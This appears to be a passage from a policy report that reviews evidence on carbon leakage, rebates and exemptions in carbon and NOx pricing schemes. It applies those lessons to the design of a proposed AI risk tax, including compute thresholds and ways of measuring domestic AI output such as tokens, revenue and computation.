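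Trade intensity is imports plus exports, divided by the sector's turnover plus imports, counting only trade with countries outside the EU's carbon market. Emission intensity is kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added, including emissions from the electricity the sector uses. A sector qualifies if the product of these two measures exceeds 0.2, and sectors just below that can apply for a closer assessment.

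A cement industry might have a trade intensity of 12%, the figure Kaufman and colleagues report for the United States in 2018. If each tonne of cement causes 0.7 tonnes of emissions and adds €40 of value, emission intensity is 17.5 kilograms per euro. The indicator is then 0.12 × 17.5 = 2.1, over ten times the threshold, although the industry trades little. A machine-tool industry with a trade intensity of 60% and emissions of 0.1 kilograms per euro has an indicator of only 0.06 and does not qualify. It would have qualified under the rules that applied until 2020, because a trade intensity above 30% was enough by itself.

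The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the US House in 2009 but never became law, set separate thresholds for trade and cost. To qualify, an industry needed a trade intensity of at least 15% and either energy or carbon costs of at least 5% of the value of its shipments. The trade threshold did not apply if either cost exceeded 20%, which is how lime qualified. Kaufman and colleagues applied the same thresholds to 2016–2018 data and found that the number of eligible industries had fallen from 46 to 14. Part of the fall came from a change in industrial classification that merged the original 46 into 32. The biggest cause was cheaper energy, which has little to do with how readily a producer would move abroad.

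For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, Martin, Muûls, de Preux and Wagner (2014) had interviewers telephone managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries in 2009. The interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production abroad or close the site. They scored the answers from 1, for no effect, to 5, for complete closure, with 3 meaning a loss of at least 10% of production or jobs. The average score was below 2. To estimate what free allowances achieved, the interviewers also asked how the answer would change if the firm received them for 80% of its emissions.

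An efficient scheme gives each additional allowance to the firm where it most reduces expected damage from relocation. Firms that would stay without allowances or leave despite them should receive none. Martin and colleagues calculated that distributing the same number of allowances in this way would cut the total risk of job losses by more than half.

*On the Empirical Content of Carbon Leakage Criteria in the EU ETS* (2014), a companion paper by the same four economists, uses answers from almost 400 managers at regulated firms. Firms in emission-intensive industries were more likely to expect to move, but overall trade exposure did not predict the risk of moving. Two simple changes to the EU's test for carbon leakage risk would have let European governments sell more allowances and raise up to €3 billion a year.

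Managers had some reason to exaggerate the risk of relocation, which makes the low average more convincing. But a forecast in an interview is weaker evidence than an actual move, and an allowance cost only about €15 at the time. The EU has since stopped letting sectors qualify on trade exposure alone, the part of the test that these results most clearly undermined. Yet the sectors on its list still account for more than 90% of industrial emissions.

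### Whether industry moved

Economists who modelled carbon pricing in advance predicted leakage rates from 2% to 130%, according to Monjon and Quirion's *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS*. In one cement model they review, allocating free allowances by current output reduced leakage from 50% to 9% at a carbon price of €20. The 50% is probably too high, since the model did not let producers replace clinker with cleaner materials. In a similar model of steel, updating allocations every five years roughly halved leakage.

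In an American model by Fischer and Fox, however, rebates barely changed the leakage rate, because foreign emissions rose less but domestic emissions also fell less. In the earlier example of 60% leakage, the tax cut risky training at home by 20 units and raised it abroad by 12. A rebate that halved both figures would leave the leakage rate unchanged but shrink the worldwide reduction from 8 units to 4. A government that measured only how much activity moved abroad would see a fall from 12 units to 6 and judge the rebate a success.

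Studies of what actually happened have found little or no leakage:

- Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, compared trade flows, and the carbon embodied in them, in 2004, 2007 and 2011. They found no evidence that the carbon market had shifted emissions abroad.
- Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016), in *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries under the EU ETS*, found that the allowance price had no significant effect on the EU's net imports of either product.
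- Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, followed the regional emissions of 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014. The 261 that were subject to the EU's market did not shift emissions out of Europe relative to the others, even though they already had sites elsewhere.

In *Does the EU Emissions Trading System Induce Investment Leakage?*, Koch and Basse Mama (2019) compared regulated German multinationals with similar unregulated ones and found no general move abroad. But a small group of regulated firms did expand outside the EU. Most were in lighter industries, such as machinery and car parts, where moving production is relatively easy.

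These results don't show that free allowances prevented leakage. Nearly all manufacturers in the studies received most of their allowances free, so there was no comparable group of heavy industries paying the full price. Allowance prices were also low, never much above €30 in these years and below €10 from 2012 to 2014. Even the full cost would have been trivial for a typical machinery maker, so free allowances can hardly explain why it stayed.

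At €10 an allowance, a cement plant emitting 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker would have owed €8 per tonne of clinker without free allocation, a noticeable sum for such a cheap product. But a kiln costs hundreds of millions of euros, and carrying cement far overland can easily cost more than €8 a tonne. Free allowances may have mattered for plants near ports, where imports arrive cheaply by sea.

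Low prices and immobile plants could therefore explain most of the result, even without free allowances. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices between countries do not cause leakage. The evidence is thinnest for high charges on activities that can move easily, and an AI risk tax might be such a charge.

### Whether plants became cleaner

Evidence that firms keep cutting their emissions under a rebate is stronger, and the best example is Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that cause smog and acid rain. Since 1992 the operators of large boilers have paid a charge on each kilogram they emit. The government keeps less than 1% for administration and returns the rest in proportion to the useful energy each plant produces. This is a share-based refund:

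refund to a plant = total revenue × (plant's energy ÷ all plants' energy)

Sweden charged plants 40 kronor (a little over €4) per kilogram of NOx emitted and refunded the money according to how much energy each plant produced (Sterner and Höglund Isaksson 2006, *Refunded Emission Payments Theory, Distribution of Costs, and Swedish Experience of NOx Abatement*). By 2000 average emissions were about 0.25 kilograms per megawatt-hour, so plants received a refund of roughly 10 kronor per megawatt-hour. For each megawatt-hour, a plant emitting 0.35 kilograms paid 14 kronor and lost 4 overall, while one emitting 0.15 paid 6 and gained 4. Both saved almost the full 40 kronor for each kilogram they cut, but not quite all of it, because paying less into the fund slightly reduced their own refunds.

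Average emission intensity fell by about 40% between 1992 and 2000, from roughly 0.41 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Total emissions fell by only about a sixth, because the plants in the scheme produced over a third more energy. Some of the increase came from smaller boilers that joined in 1996 and 1997. The fall in intensity overstates what the charge achieved, because boilers were subject to other pollution rules and some would have become cleaner anyway. But intensity fell fastest in the first years, when operators had just installed instruments and begun to pay. Höglund Isaksson (2005), in *Abatement Costs in Response to the Swedish Charge on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions*, found that many of the early cuts cost little or nothing. Operators could make some of them by adjusting combustion once they could see the readings.

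The refund also made a high charge politically possible, because industry had less reason to fight a charge whose revenue would be returned to it. *Environmental Taxes* (Millock, Nauges and Sterner, 2004) compares Sweden's charge of more than €4,000 a tonne with a French tax of about €46 a tonne on the same pollutants.

Sweden designed the refund to avoid putting large boilers at a disadvantage to small ones, which were exempt from the charge because continuous monitoring would have cost them too much. The refund was not meant to stop production from moving abroad, since boilers that heat Swedish towns can't move. The Swedish record therefore provides evidence about the incentive to pollute less, but little about international leakage.

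*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar response in the EU's carbon market. It matched regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated firms and estimated that the market had reduced emissions by 14–16%. Output did not detectably fall, and the regulated firms did not buy more goods from unregulated suppliers. As the profit model predicts, they invested in cleaner production even while receiving most of their allowances free.

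### The schemes in late 2026

The EU is replacing free allowances with a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), in the sectors where it can apply one. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen became liable for the charge at the start of 2026. The European Parliament's research service notes that it does not cover every sector at risk of leakage (EPRS, 2026). Where it does apply, domestic producers lose their free allowances as the charge rises, so that they do not have a double advantage over importers.

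Current law removes 2.5% of free allocation in sectors covered by the border charge in 2026, 48.5% in 2030 and all of it in 2034. In July 2026, the Commission proposed slowing the phase-out so that it ends in 2038. According to ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets, 15% of the phased-out allocation would return from 2028. If that applies to each year's scheduled loss, a plant would lose about 41% of its free allowances in 2030 instead of 48.5%, and would still have 15% in 2034. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out of balance* that sectors outside the border charge would keep free allocation throughout 2031–2040, with no phase-out.

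The proposal would also require a firm to invest an amount equal to the full value of its free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. The firm would receive 80% of the allowances when officials approved its plan and the rest after they had verified the work. A firm that moved its activities outside the EU would have to return allowances. These conditions would weaken the allowances as protection against foreign competition. A steelmaker that has to spend the whole sum on a new furnace can't also use it to lower its prices, unless it was going to buy the furnace anyway.

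Graichen and colleagues object that the wider reform would put too many allowances on the market and lower the carbon price. That would be worse than generous free allocation alone, because a lower price gives every firm less reason to cut emissions.

The EU's governments and Parliament spent the autumn negotiating further concessions:

- In November they provisionally agreed to provide about 121 million more free allowances for 2026–2030, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). The Commission had proposed 88 million and valued its plan at €6 billion, so the larger package would be worth about €8 billion.
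- On 1 December they provisionally agreed to extend the border charge to 417 products made largely of steel, iron or aluminium from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal also creates a procedure for temporary exemptions.
- The July proposal itself is not yet law. A leaked compromise contained concessions on free allowances that alarmed environmental groups, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). The reform has since passed an important vote but still faces opposition from the centre-right, as the headline of Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) indicates.

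The longer list of products addresses a weakness that Kaufman and colleagues identified in 2020. If a border charge covers steel but not cars, it gives carmakers a reason to build cars abroad with untaxed steel and import them.

The proposed delay to 2038 suggests that free allowances are hard to withdraw. The border charge took effect on schedule in January 2026, but within seven months the Commission proposed keeping some free allowances for another four years. A government that introduced a temporary AI rebate should expect similar pressure to extend it.

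Canada ended its federal consumer fuel charge in April 2025 but kept output-based pricing for industry. The federal government's published schedule set the industrial price at C$110 a tonne for 2026. The federal system is a backstop for provinces without an adequate system of their own, and most large emitters fall under provincial systems of similar design.

If credits are tradable, a generous benchmark can lower the reward for each tonne of emissions cut, which it does not do under the fixed tax in the profit model. In Alberta, for example, plants that beat their benchmark earn credits, which they can sell to plants that miss it. By 2025, so many credits had built up that they traded for less than half the official price of C$95. A plant that could cut a tonne for C$60 then had no reason to do it, because it could buy a credit for less. In November 2025, the federal and Albertan governments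 agreed to work towards an effective price of C$130.

California extended its carbon market in 2025, and it will now run until 2045.

### Why the method worked for cement and boilers

Rebates are easiest to apply to products a government can count. A tonne of clinker is much the same from any kiln, and a megawatt-hour of heat is the same from any boiler. Few people would make unwanted clinker to collect a rebate, because each tonne costs far more to produce than the free allowances are worth. Steel is harder to rebate because producers can make it from ore or scrap, with very different emissions. Kaufman and colleagues note that a government must decide whether each method gets its own benchmark. A single benchmark rewards producers for switching to the cleaner method, but separate benchmarks protect existing plants.

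Where products vary too much for a product benchmark, the EU bases free allowances on the heat or fuel a plant uses. Most of the extra allowances in November's deal go to plants under heat and fuel benchmarks. These benchmarks are a poor substitute for counting output, because a factory that saves energy may lose allowances. Paying AI developers for the computing power they use would have the same fault.

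Regulators also need to measure emissions cheaply and in a way that firms can't easily dispute. They can calculate a kiln's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel and limestone that go into it. Nitrogen oxide emissions depend on how a boiler burns its fuel, so Sweden needed continuous monitoring. In both cases, regulators can determine what a plant has already emitted, whereas a regulator assessing a new AI model would have to estimate harm that had not happened yet.

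The EU bases its free allocation for cement on clinker. Clinker and the emissions from making it come from the same kiln, so a firm that keeps producing clinker in the EU also keeps those emissions under EU rules. However, a firm that replaces some of its clinker with cleaner materials receives fewer allowances. A rebate per tonne of cement would reward that replacement. But unless the rules excluded imported clinker, a firm could also collect the rebate by importing clinker and grinding it in Europe, leaving most of the emissions abroad. Similarly, a developer could train its models abroad, run them in domestic data centres and still receive a rebate per token in full.

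## Exemptions and reduced rates instead of rebates

A government that exempts a firm from the tax doesn't have to count the firm's output or set a benchmark, and the firm can't earn rebates by generating text that nobody reads. These advantages help explain why exemptions are so common. *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production* (Gerster and Lamp, 2024) cites an OECD database that lists roughly 2,400 exemptions from environmental taxes worldwide. But an exempt firm saves no tax by becoming cleaner or safer.

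### What a safer model saves

In the earlier example, the tax is $4 per risk point. Developer A's output carries 0.5 points per unit and costs $6.00 to produce, B's carries 0.3 points and costs $6.80, and an untaxed foreign rival sells at $7.00. If the government exempts A and B, they can sell at $6.00 and $6.80 and keep their customers, as they can with the rebate. But suppose A can cut its intensity by 0.1 points for $0.30 per unit. Under the full tax, with or without a rebate, A makes the cut because it saves $0.40 in tax per unit. If A is exempt, it has no tax to save and doesn't make the cut. The exemption also restores A's 80-cent cost advantage over B.

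An 80% discount lowers the tax to $0.80 per point. The same safety measure then saves A only 8 cents, a fifth of what it would save at the full rate, so A again doesn't buy it. A pays $0.40 in tax per unit and can sell at $6.40, as it would with the output-based rebate. B pays $0.24 and has to charge $7.04, so it loses its price-conscious customers to the foreign rival. The discount is worth $1.60 per unit to A and only $0.96 to B, because A owed more before the discount.

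In the profit model, a discount of share d lowers the tax rate in both conditions, whereas a rebate changes only the price condition:

Intensity condition: −c′(μ) = (1 − d)τ

Price condition: p = c(μ) + (1 − d)τμ

For the industry of average developers in the earlier example, the results are:

| | Intensity | Price | Units sold | Total risk points | Loss compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
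| Full exemption | 0.7 | $5.80 | 122 | 85.4 | $97.40 |
| 80% discount | 0.64 | $6.34 | 117 | 74.6 | $58.60 |
| Output-based rebate | 0.4 | $6.40 | 116 | 46.4 | $12.80 |

The discount and the rebate keep almost the same amount of production at home, but the discount leaves about 60% more risk.

### Discounts in Britain and Germany

In April 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that added about 15% to a typical firm's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could get an 80% discount, which reduced the increase to about 3%, if they agreed to meet a target for energy use or carbon emissions.

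Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014) compared the two groups of plants up to 2004 in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*. A simple comparison could have misled them, because a plant that expected to use less energy anyway had more reason to accept a target. They therefore relied on eligibility, which depended on whether an older pollution law covered the plant's activities. For example, making glass containers qualified but recycling them did not, although both use a lot of energy. Before the levy, energy use and employment had followed similar trends at eligible and ineligible plants.

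Compared with the discounted rate, the full rate reduced energy spending as a share of output by about 18% and electricity use by 22.6%. Martin and colleagues estimate that charging every plant the full rate would have cut manufacturers' total electricity use by at least 13.4%. The discount cost the government about £366 million a year.

The targets were too weak to replace the lost incentive. By 2002, the industries with agreements had reported almost twice the carbon savings they were required to make by 2010. A plant that missed its own target kept the discount as long as the industry as a whole met its target. Ekins and Etheridge had concluded from earlier simulations that the agreements saved more carbon than a levy without discounts would have, because managers found cheap savings once they began to measure their energy use. That conclusion depends on official figures, which may have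 counted savings that firms would have made anyway. A government that exempted AI developers in return for safety commitments would have the same problem, because developers know better than officials what they already planned to do.

Martin and colleagues found no significant effect on jobs, revenue or plant closures, even though plants paying the full rate were at a disadvantage to those paying a discounted one. But the estimates do not rule out some damage. The full rate reduced employment at individual sites by an estimated 1.1%, with a margin of error from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 8%. The estimate for closures is even less precise.

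The levy was also small. Energy cost the typical plant only 1–2% of its revenue, so even at the full rate the levy took about 0.2–0.3%. A's risk tax of $2.00 per unit, by contrast, is a third of its production costs. The British results are therefore much better evidence that a discount weakens the incentive to cut than evidence that AI developers could bear a heavy tax without relief.

Germany's exemptions applied to an electricity surcharge that funded renewable energy. In 2013 the government extended them to smaller plants, which then paid only a tenth of the surcharge on their use between 1 and 10 gigawatt-hours a year. Gerster and Lamp matched 351 newly exempt plants with similar plants that still paid the full surcharge, and compared how both groups changed between 2011 and 2013. The exemption made an additional kilowatt-hour 31% cheaper, and the exempt plants used about 3% more electricity.

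Their employment and sales each rose by less than 1% relative to the other group, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The estimates rule out gains of more than about 4%. However, they cover only the first year and only plants operating in both 2011 and 2013, so they can't show whether the exemption saved any plant from closing.

### What firms do near a cut-off

Many exemptions have a cut-off at which a firm's whole liability appears or vanishes, which tax economists call a notch. If the relief goes to small firms, a firm slightly above the cut-off gains by shrinking or by splitting its activity into parts that each fall below it. The Swedish plants that kept boilers just below the threshold for the nitrogen oxide charge were doing this. If the relief goes to large firms, those just below the cut-off gain by growing.

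Germany's exemption before 2013 was of the second kind. A plant qualified if it used more than 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity and its firm spent more than 15% of its value added on electricity. Use in one year determined the exemption two years later. For a plant on course to use 9.9 gigawatt-hours in 2010, using another 0.1 would have cost €15,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the plant then used 10 gigawatt-hours in 2012, the exemption would have saved it about €319,000.

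Few plants took advantage of this. Gerster and Lamp found an unusual cluster of plants just above the cut-off only in 2010, after the surcharge had risen to about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The financial crisis had made it hard for firms to plan their electricity use in 2008 and 2009. To apply, firms also had to hire accountants and document their energy-saving practices. Only about 35% of eligible plants just above the cut-off claimed the exemption, while nearly all of the largest plants did. The paperwork deterred some gaming, but Gerster and Lamp estimate that it cost firms €290–340 million in 2012 and 2013.

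The notch may also have magnified the exemption's effect on energy use. Gerster and Lamp suggest that cheap electricity also lowered the cost of staying above the line and keeping the exemption. Plants could not easily choose their side of the line during the crisis, so those just above and just below it were otherwise alike. Two years later, the exempt plants used about 3 gigawatt-hours more than the others, roughly a third of their earlier use, but the estimate is imprecise. In a narrower sample, it falls to 1.9 gigawatt-hours and is no longer statistically significant.

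Cement makers responded more strongly to a notch in the EU's free allowances. From 2013, a plant lost half its allowances if its output in the previous year had fallen below 50% of its historical level, three-quarters if it had fallen below 25%, and all of them below 10%. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) describes a plant that used to make a million tonnes of clinker a year and now has orders for 400,000. Making another 100,000 tonnes would bring it up to 50% and preserve allowances worth €2.9 million. The emissions from the extra clinker would cost it €0.64 million at €8 a tonne of CO2. The plant could therefore lose up to about €22 on each extra tonne of clinker and still gain overall.

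Branger and colleagues estimated what 246 plants would have produced in 2012 without the rule, using earlier output, local demand and the plants' characteristics. By their estimate, 50 plants in the countries where demand had collapsed should have had their allowances reduced, but only 20 did. Clinker output was 56% higher than it would have been without the rule in Greece, and 28% higher in Spain. Across the EU, the excess was about 6.4 million tonnes, or 5% of production, and caused 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The estimate depends on the forecast of normal production, and the plausible range for the excess is 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. But cement executives confirmed the practice in interviews. Companies exported the surplus, moved production between plants, or put more clinker into their cement.

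The rule also saved few allowances. The plants received 138.1 million with it and would have received 144.5 million without it. Allocation in proportion to actual output would have required only 98.2 million, and it would have had no threshold at which a few more tonnes were worth millions.

### Exemptions an AI tax might contain

A carbon tax can exempt steelmakers and still cover power stations. An AI risk tax would fall mainly on a few companies in a single industry, nearly all of which have foreign competitors, so exempting companies for trade exposure would leave little to tax. Legislators would be more likely to exempt small developers, modest training runs, open-weight models, research and defence. None of these categories indicates how readily a developer would move abroad, and the leading developers could move even if they qualified for none of the exemptions.

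Small developers have the best administrative case for an exemption, because assessing a model's risk may cost about as much for a start-up as for a giant. But a small company can train a dangerous model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek became influential with far fewer staff than the large technology companies, and a headcount limit might exempt such a developer while taxing a bank that was only experimenting with AI. California's frontier AI law of 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but revenue is also a poor guide to risk. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a firm to escape those duties by splitting up.

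An exemption for small developers could also move business to riskier firms within the country. In the earlier example, the riskiest developer, with an intensity of 0.7, can't compete under the full tax. If it were small enough to be exempt, it could charge $5.70 and take customers from A and B, which would still pay the tax.

Training runs below a compute threshold are easier to identify. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Both thresholds determine which rules a developer must follow, but a legislature could easily use them for a tax.

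Suppose the tax is $1 million for every 10^24 operations, with an exemption for runs up to 10^26. A run 1% below the threshold would owe nothing, and one 1% above it would owe $101 million. Many developers would stop just short. That would be useful if danger rose and fell with training compute, but the connection is loose:

- Models that work with text, images or biological data need very different amounts of compute.
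- A developer can get more from a smaller model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.
- A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the larger model's abilities without repeating its training.
- The training total doesn't depend on who can use the model or what safeguards it has.

Compute is still a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check it. It works better as a first filter for deciding which models to examine than as the only test for an exemption. The EU's regulators can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because many businesses use it. This makes the threshold harder to game, but similar discretion in a tax would leave developers less certain of what they owed.

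A developer might also try to divide one large run into several smaller ones, by training a base model below the threshold and improving it later. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A tax would need a similar rule, and another for how much each company owes when one trains the base model and another improves it.

Open-weight models let outside researchers inspect them closely, which can help safety work. The AI Act exempts them from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. A tax exemption that also covered models posing systemic risk would be dangerous, because a developer could escape a large bill by publishing the model. It could not then recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

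**Research** is hard to separate from commercial development. The AI Act excludes models built solely for scientific research, but a company can describe almost any training run as research until it sells the result. If the danger arises during training, a research exemption from the tax would apply when the tax was most needed. Faivre and Cen point to a related difficulty in deciding what counts as AI, since running a search engine uses electricity and the searches may later supply training data.

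Leakage is little reason to exempt defence if the ministry refuses to use foreign models. The government would pay some of the tax itself through higher prices, but the tax would still reward the developer for reducing risk. If legislators exempted defence anyway, they could limit the exemption to the military share of a model's use. Otherwise, a developer could sell a few copies to the armed forces and claim relief for the whole training run.

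### A tax-free allowance

A government can relieve small developers without a notch by exempting the first part of every developer's liability. In the compute example, each developer would pay nothing on its first 10^26 operations a year and the full rate on the rest. A developer 1% over the line would owe $1 million instead of $101 million. One that used five times the tax-free amount would owe $400 million instead of $500 million and would still save $1 million for every 10^24 operations it cut.

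Germany's revised exemption from its electricity surcharge charged plants the full rate on the first units they used and a reduced rate on the rest. In 2013 the full rate was 5.28 cents per kilowatt-hour. An exempt plant using 9 gigawatt-hours paid the full rate on the first gigawatt-hour and a tenth of it on the other eight, for a total of €95,040. It would have paid the same if the first 7.2 gigawatt-hours had been free and the rest had been charged at the full rate. Under that design, however, the plant would have saved €52.80 in surcharge for each megawatt-hour it cut, instead of €5.28.

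For a tax on risk itself, the same change would restore A's full $4 reward for each point it cut, but a developer whose total risk was below the allowance would still have no reason to reduce it. The allowance also protects output less than an exemption does. Because its size is fixed, it works like a lump-sum rebate, and a developer above the allowance still owes the full tax on each extra unit. A would again have to charge $8.00 to cover the cost of another sale, and would lose that sale to the foreign rival, which charges $7.00. An allowance that grew with domestic output would protect those sales, but it would be an output-based rebate and would need a definition of output.

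The allowance doesn't remove the reward for splitting a company either. Five companies with 10^26 operations each would owe nothing, while one company with the same total would owe $400 million. To prevent this, the government would have to give a single allowance to each group of affiliated companies and decide when a start-up that depends on a larger developer's money and computers belongs to that developer's group.

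## What would count as domestic AI output

A steel plant emits carbon where it makes steel, but AI production is easier to split across countries. A company registered in Ireland can train a model in Norway, run it in Texas and sell its answers to a customer in Brazil. Any of the four countries could claim the output as its own, and a rebate protects only the activity it pays for against relocation.

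### Training, serving and ownership

The place where a model runs is the easiest to establish. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI models in use, rates restricting inference to a chosen jurisdiction as ready to deploy. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers choose a region, and Anthropic offers a setting with two values, "us" and "global". When inference is restricted this way, the audit logs stay in the same jurisdiction, where a tax office could inspect them. A request sent under the "global" setting might run anywhere, so a developer would have to show where it ran before claiming a rebate.

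Training is harder to assign to one country because it has several stages. A developer could train a base model abroad, finish it at home and call the result domestic.

Ownership is a poor test of where AI activity takes place. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, records the operator's nationality separately from the host country, because a country can host many data centres while American companies run the most expensive ones. The EU gives steel plants free emissions allowances regardless of who owns them. An AI rebate that worked the same way would pay foreign companies to serve their models from domestic data centres, which makes sense if the aim is to keep that activity within reach of domestic inspectors. A rebate based on ownership would pay domestic companies even if they trained and served all their models abroad.

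### Tokens served

A rebate per token would use the counts that developers already keep for billing. Those counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, it kept the price per token but changed the tokenizer, and warned that the same input could produce up to about 35% more tokens. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports increases of 32–34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42–45% for smaller ones, although it did not compare identical texts. Anthropic made the change to improve how the model processes text, but under the $1.60 rebate in the earlier example, a third more tokens would raise the payment for the same text to $2.13.

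A developer could double a per-token rebate by splitting the same text into twice as many tokens. If it also halved its price per token, its customers would pay the same as before.

Customers have a reason to object when a developer overcharges them, but they can't check the token count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, built an algorithm that lets a provider overreport tokens without raising suspicion. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the algorithm. They propose charging by the character instead. A rebate per character of delivered text would also remove the gain from redefining or misreporting tokens.

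Irwin and colleagues worry that companies will report too few tokens to pay less tax. A rebate would instead encourage companies to report too many. The audit that Irwin and colleagues propose could work in both cases. Cloud companies would check a developer's counts against their own logs. If that failed, officials would use the average count for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model generates its text. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods have yet to be worked out. Cloud companies also sometimes have a financial interest in the developers they would be checking. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, and the rise in Anthropic's valuation made up nearly half of Amazon's profits in one recent earnings report, according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026).

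Accurate counts can also include useless work. Roytburg describes Amazon employees who reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. The Decoder reports that some Meta employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals. Meta's leaderboard recorded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would earn $96 million in rebates at $1.60 per million tokens. These employees were competing mainly for status, so a cash payment would probably lead to more useless work.

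Limiting the rebate to tokens sold to unaffiliated customers would exclude tokens used by a developer's own staff. The government would also need separate rebate rates for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.7 and $25 per million output tokens, so a single rate per token would reward customers and developers for feeding the model long documents.

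A developer can count the tokens its free chatbot produces, but the government has no payments to check the total against. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many tokens other people generate with it. The government could instead pay the rebate to the company running the model, but that company did not pay the tax on training it, and the model may come from an untaxed foreign developer.

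### Revenue

Revenue appears in audited accounts, and redefining a token does not change it. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that his bill taxes the higher of token value and revenue to stop companies from gaming the definition of a token. A rebate would need to do the reverse and pay on the lower of the two.

Companies can inflate revenue by trading with each other. Suppose two developers each buy $100 million of AI services from the other. The payments cancel out, but a 10% rebate on revenue would give each developer $10 million. Companies in the industry already invest in their own suppliers and customers, which an analyst quoted by Roytburg calls "circular activity". Fortune (2026) reports that Casar's bill taxes certain transactions with affiliated companies, presumably so that a company can't hide sales inside its own group. A rebate would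 have to exclude such transactions. It could also subtract purchases of AI services from sales, which would reduce the two developers' claims to zero.

Bundled products raise a similar difficulty, because a company that sells office software with an AI assistant decides how much of the subscription price to attribute to the assistant. Faivre and Cen expect taxed firms to relabel their AI activities as something else, but a rebate on AI revenue would encourage them to relabel other products as AI.

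Revenue also varies with price. If two developers serve the same number of equally risky answers and one charges twice as much, that developer receives twice the rebate.

The rules would have to define which revenue is domestic. Senator Wyden's proposed tax goes by the place of computation and would apply to operators' receipts from data centres in the United States, according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026). If a rebate followed the same rule, a developer that ran its models in its own data centre would have no receipts from outside customers for the computing, and officials would have to estimate what the developer would have paid another operator for it.

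Free services would earn no rebate unless the rules counted their advertising income. The developer of a free open-weight model earns nothing from downloads, so it would pay the full training tax. Denying the rebate would avoid paying companies to publish models they can't recall, but it would give open-weight developers more reason to train abroad.

### Computation performed

A government could instead meter the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a data centre performs, or estimate them from chip use. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already collect data on how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training or inference. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) proposed counting computing power as well as tokens so that companies could not avoid tax by manipulating their token counts.

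The meter has to record the operations a chip actually performs. One estimate in *AI Cap-and-Trade* assumes that an Nvidia H100 achieves half its maximum rating. If the government paid according to the rating, the owner of that chip would receive twice as much as it should.

A rebate based on the number of operations would reward waste even if the operations were measured perfectly. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that improves its model so that the same 1,000 tokens take half as many operations. Its rebate would fall by half. A developer could also keep an inefficient model in service, or run unnecessary calculations, whenever the rebate exceeded the cost of electricity and chips.

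Computation is the easiest unit to apply to free and open-weight models, because it can be measured regardless of who made the model or whether users pay for it. But the rebate would then go to whoever runs the chips, including a company running a foreign model. Models run on personal computers would not be counted.

### Models released

Counting models is hard because it is unclear what counts as one model. Developers release models in several sizes and update them often, and other companies adapt them for particular uses. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is a developer at all. If each release earned a payment, many of these companies would claim to be developers and would call each minor variant a new model.

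A minimum size would exclude trivial models, but it would encourage developers to enlarge models that fell just short of it. If payments rose with a model's abilities, the government would be paying for the abilities that may make the model dangerous.

This unit gives free and open-weight models full credit, so it would pay companies to publish weights. A release on the internet also has no location, so the government would still need to decide whether a domestic model is one trained in the country or one owned by a domestic company.

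### What each pairing protects

Paid use by unaffiliated customers, counted in characters and limited by revenue, is probably the hardest of these outputs to inflate. However, it measures how much AI companies serve their models to customers, and the tax may fall on training the models.

| Tax on | Rebate on | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic training | Tokens served from domestic data centres | Serving | Training can leave |
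| Domestic training | The same tokens, but only from models trained and taxed at home | Serving and, in part, training | Officials must trace where each model was trained |
| Domestic training | Domestic training computation | Training | Cancels the tax on scale |
| Domestic training | Revenue booked at home | Sales offices and reported revenue | Training and serving can leave |
| Domestic training | Models trained at home | Mostly small training runs | Large runs can leave |
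| Tokens sold to domestic customers | Tokens served from domestic data centres | Serving, including exports | Subsidises serving that the tax does not threaten |

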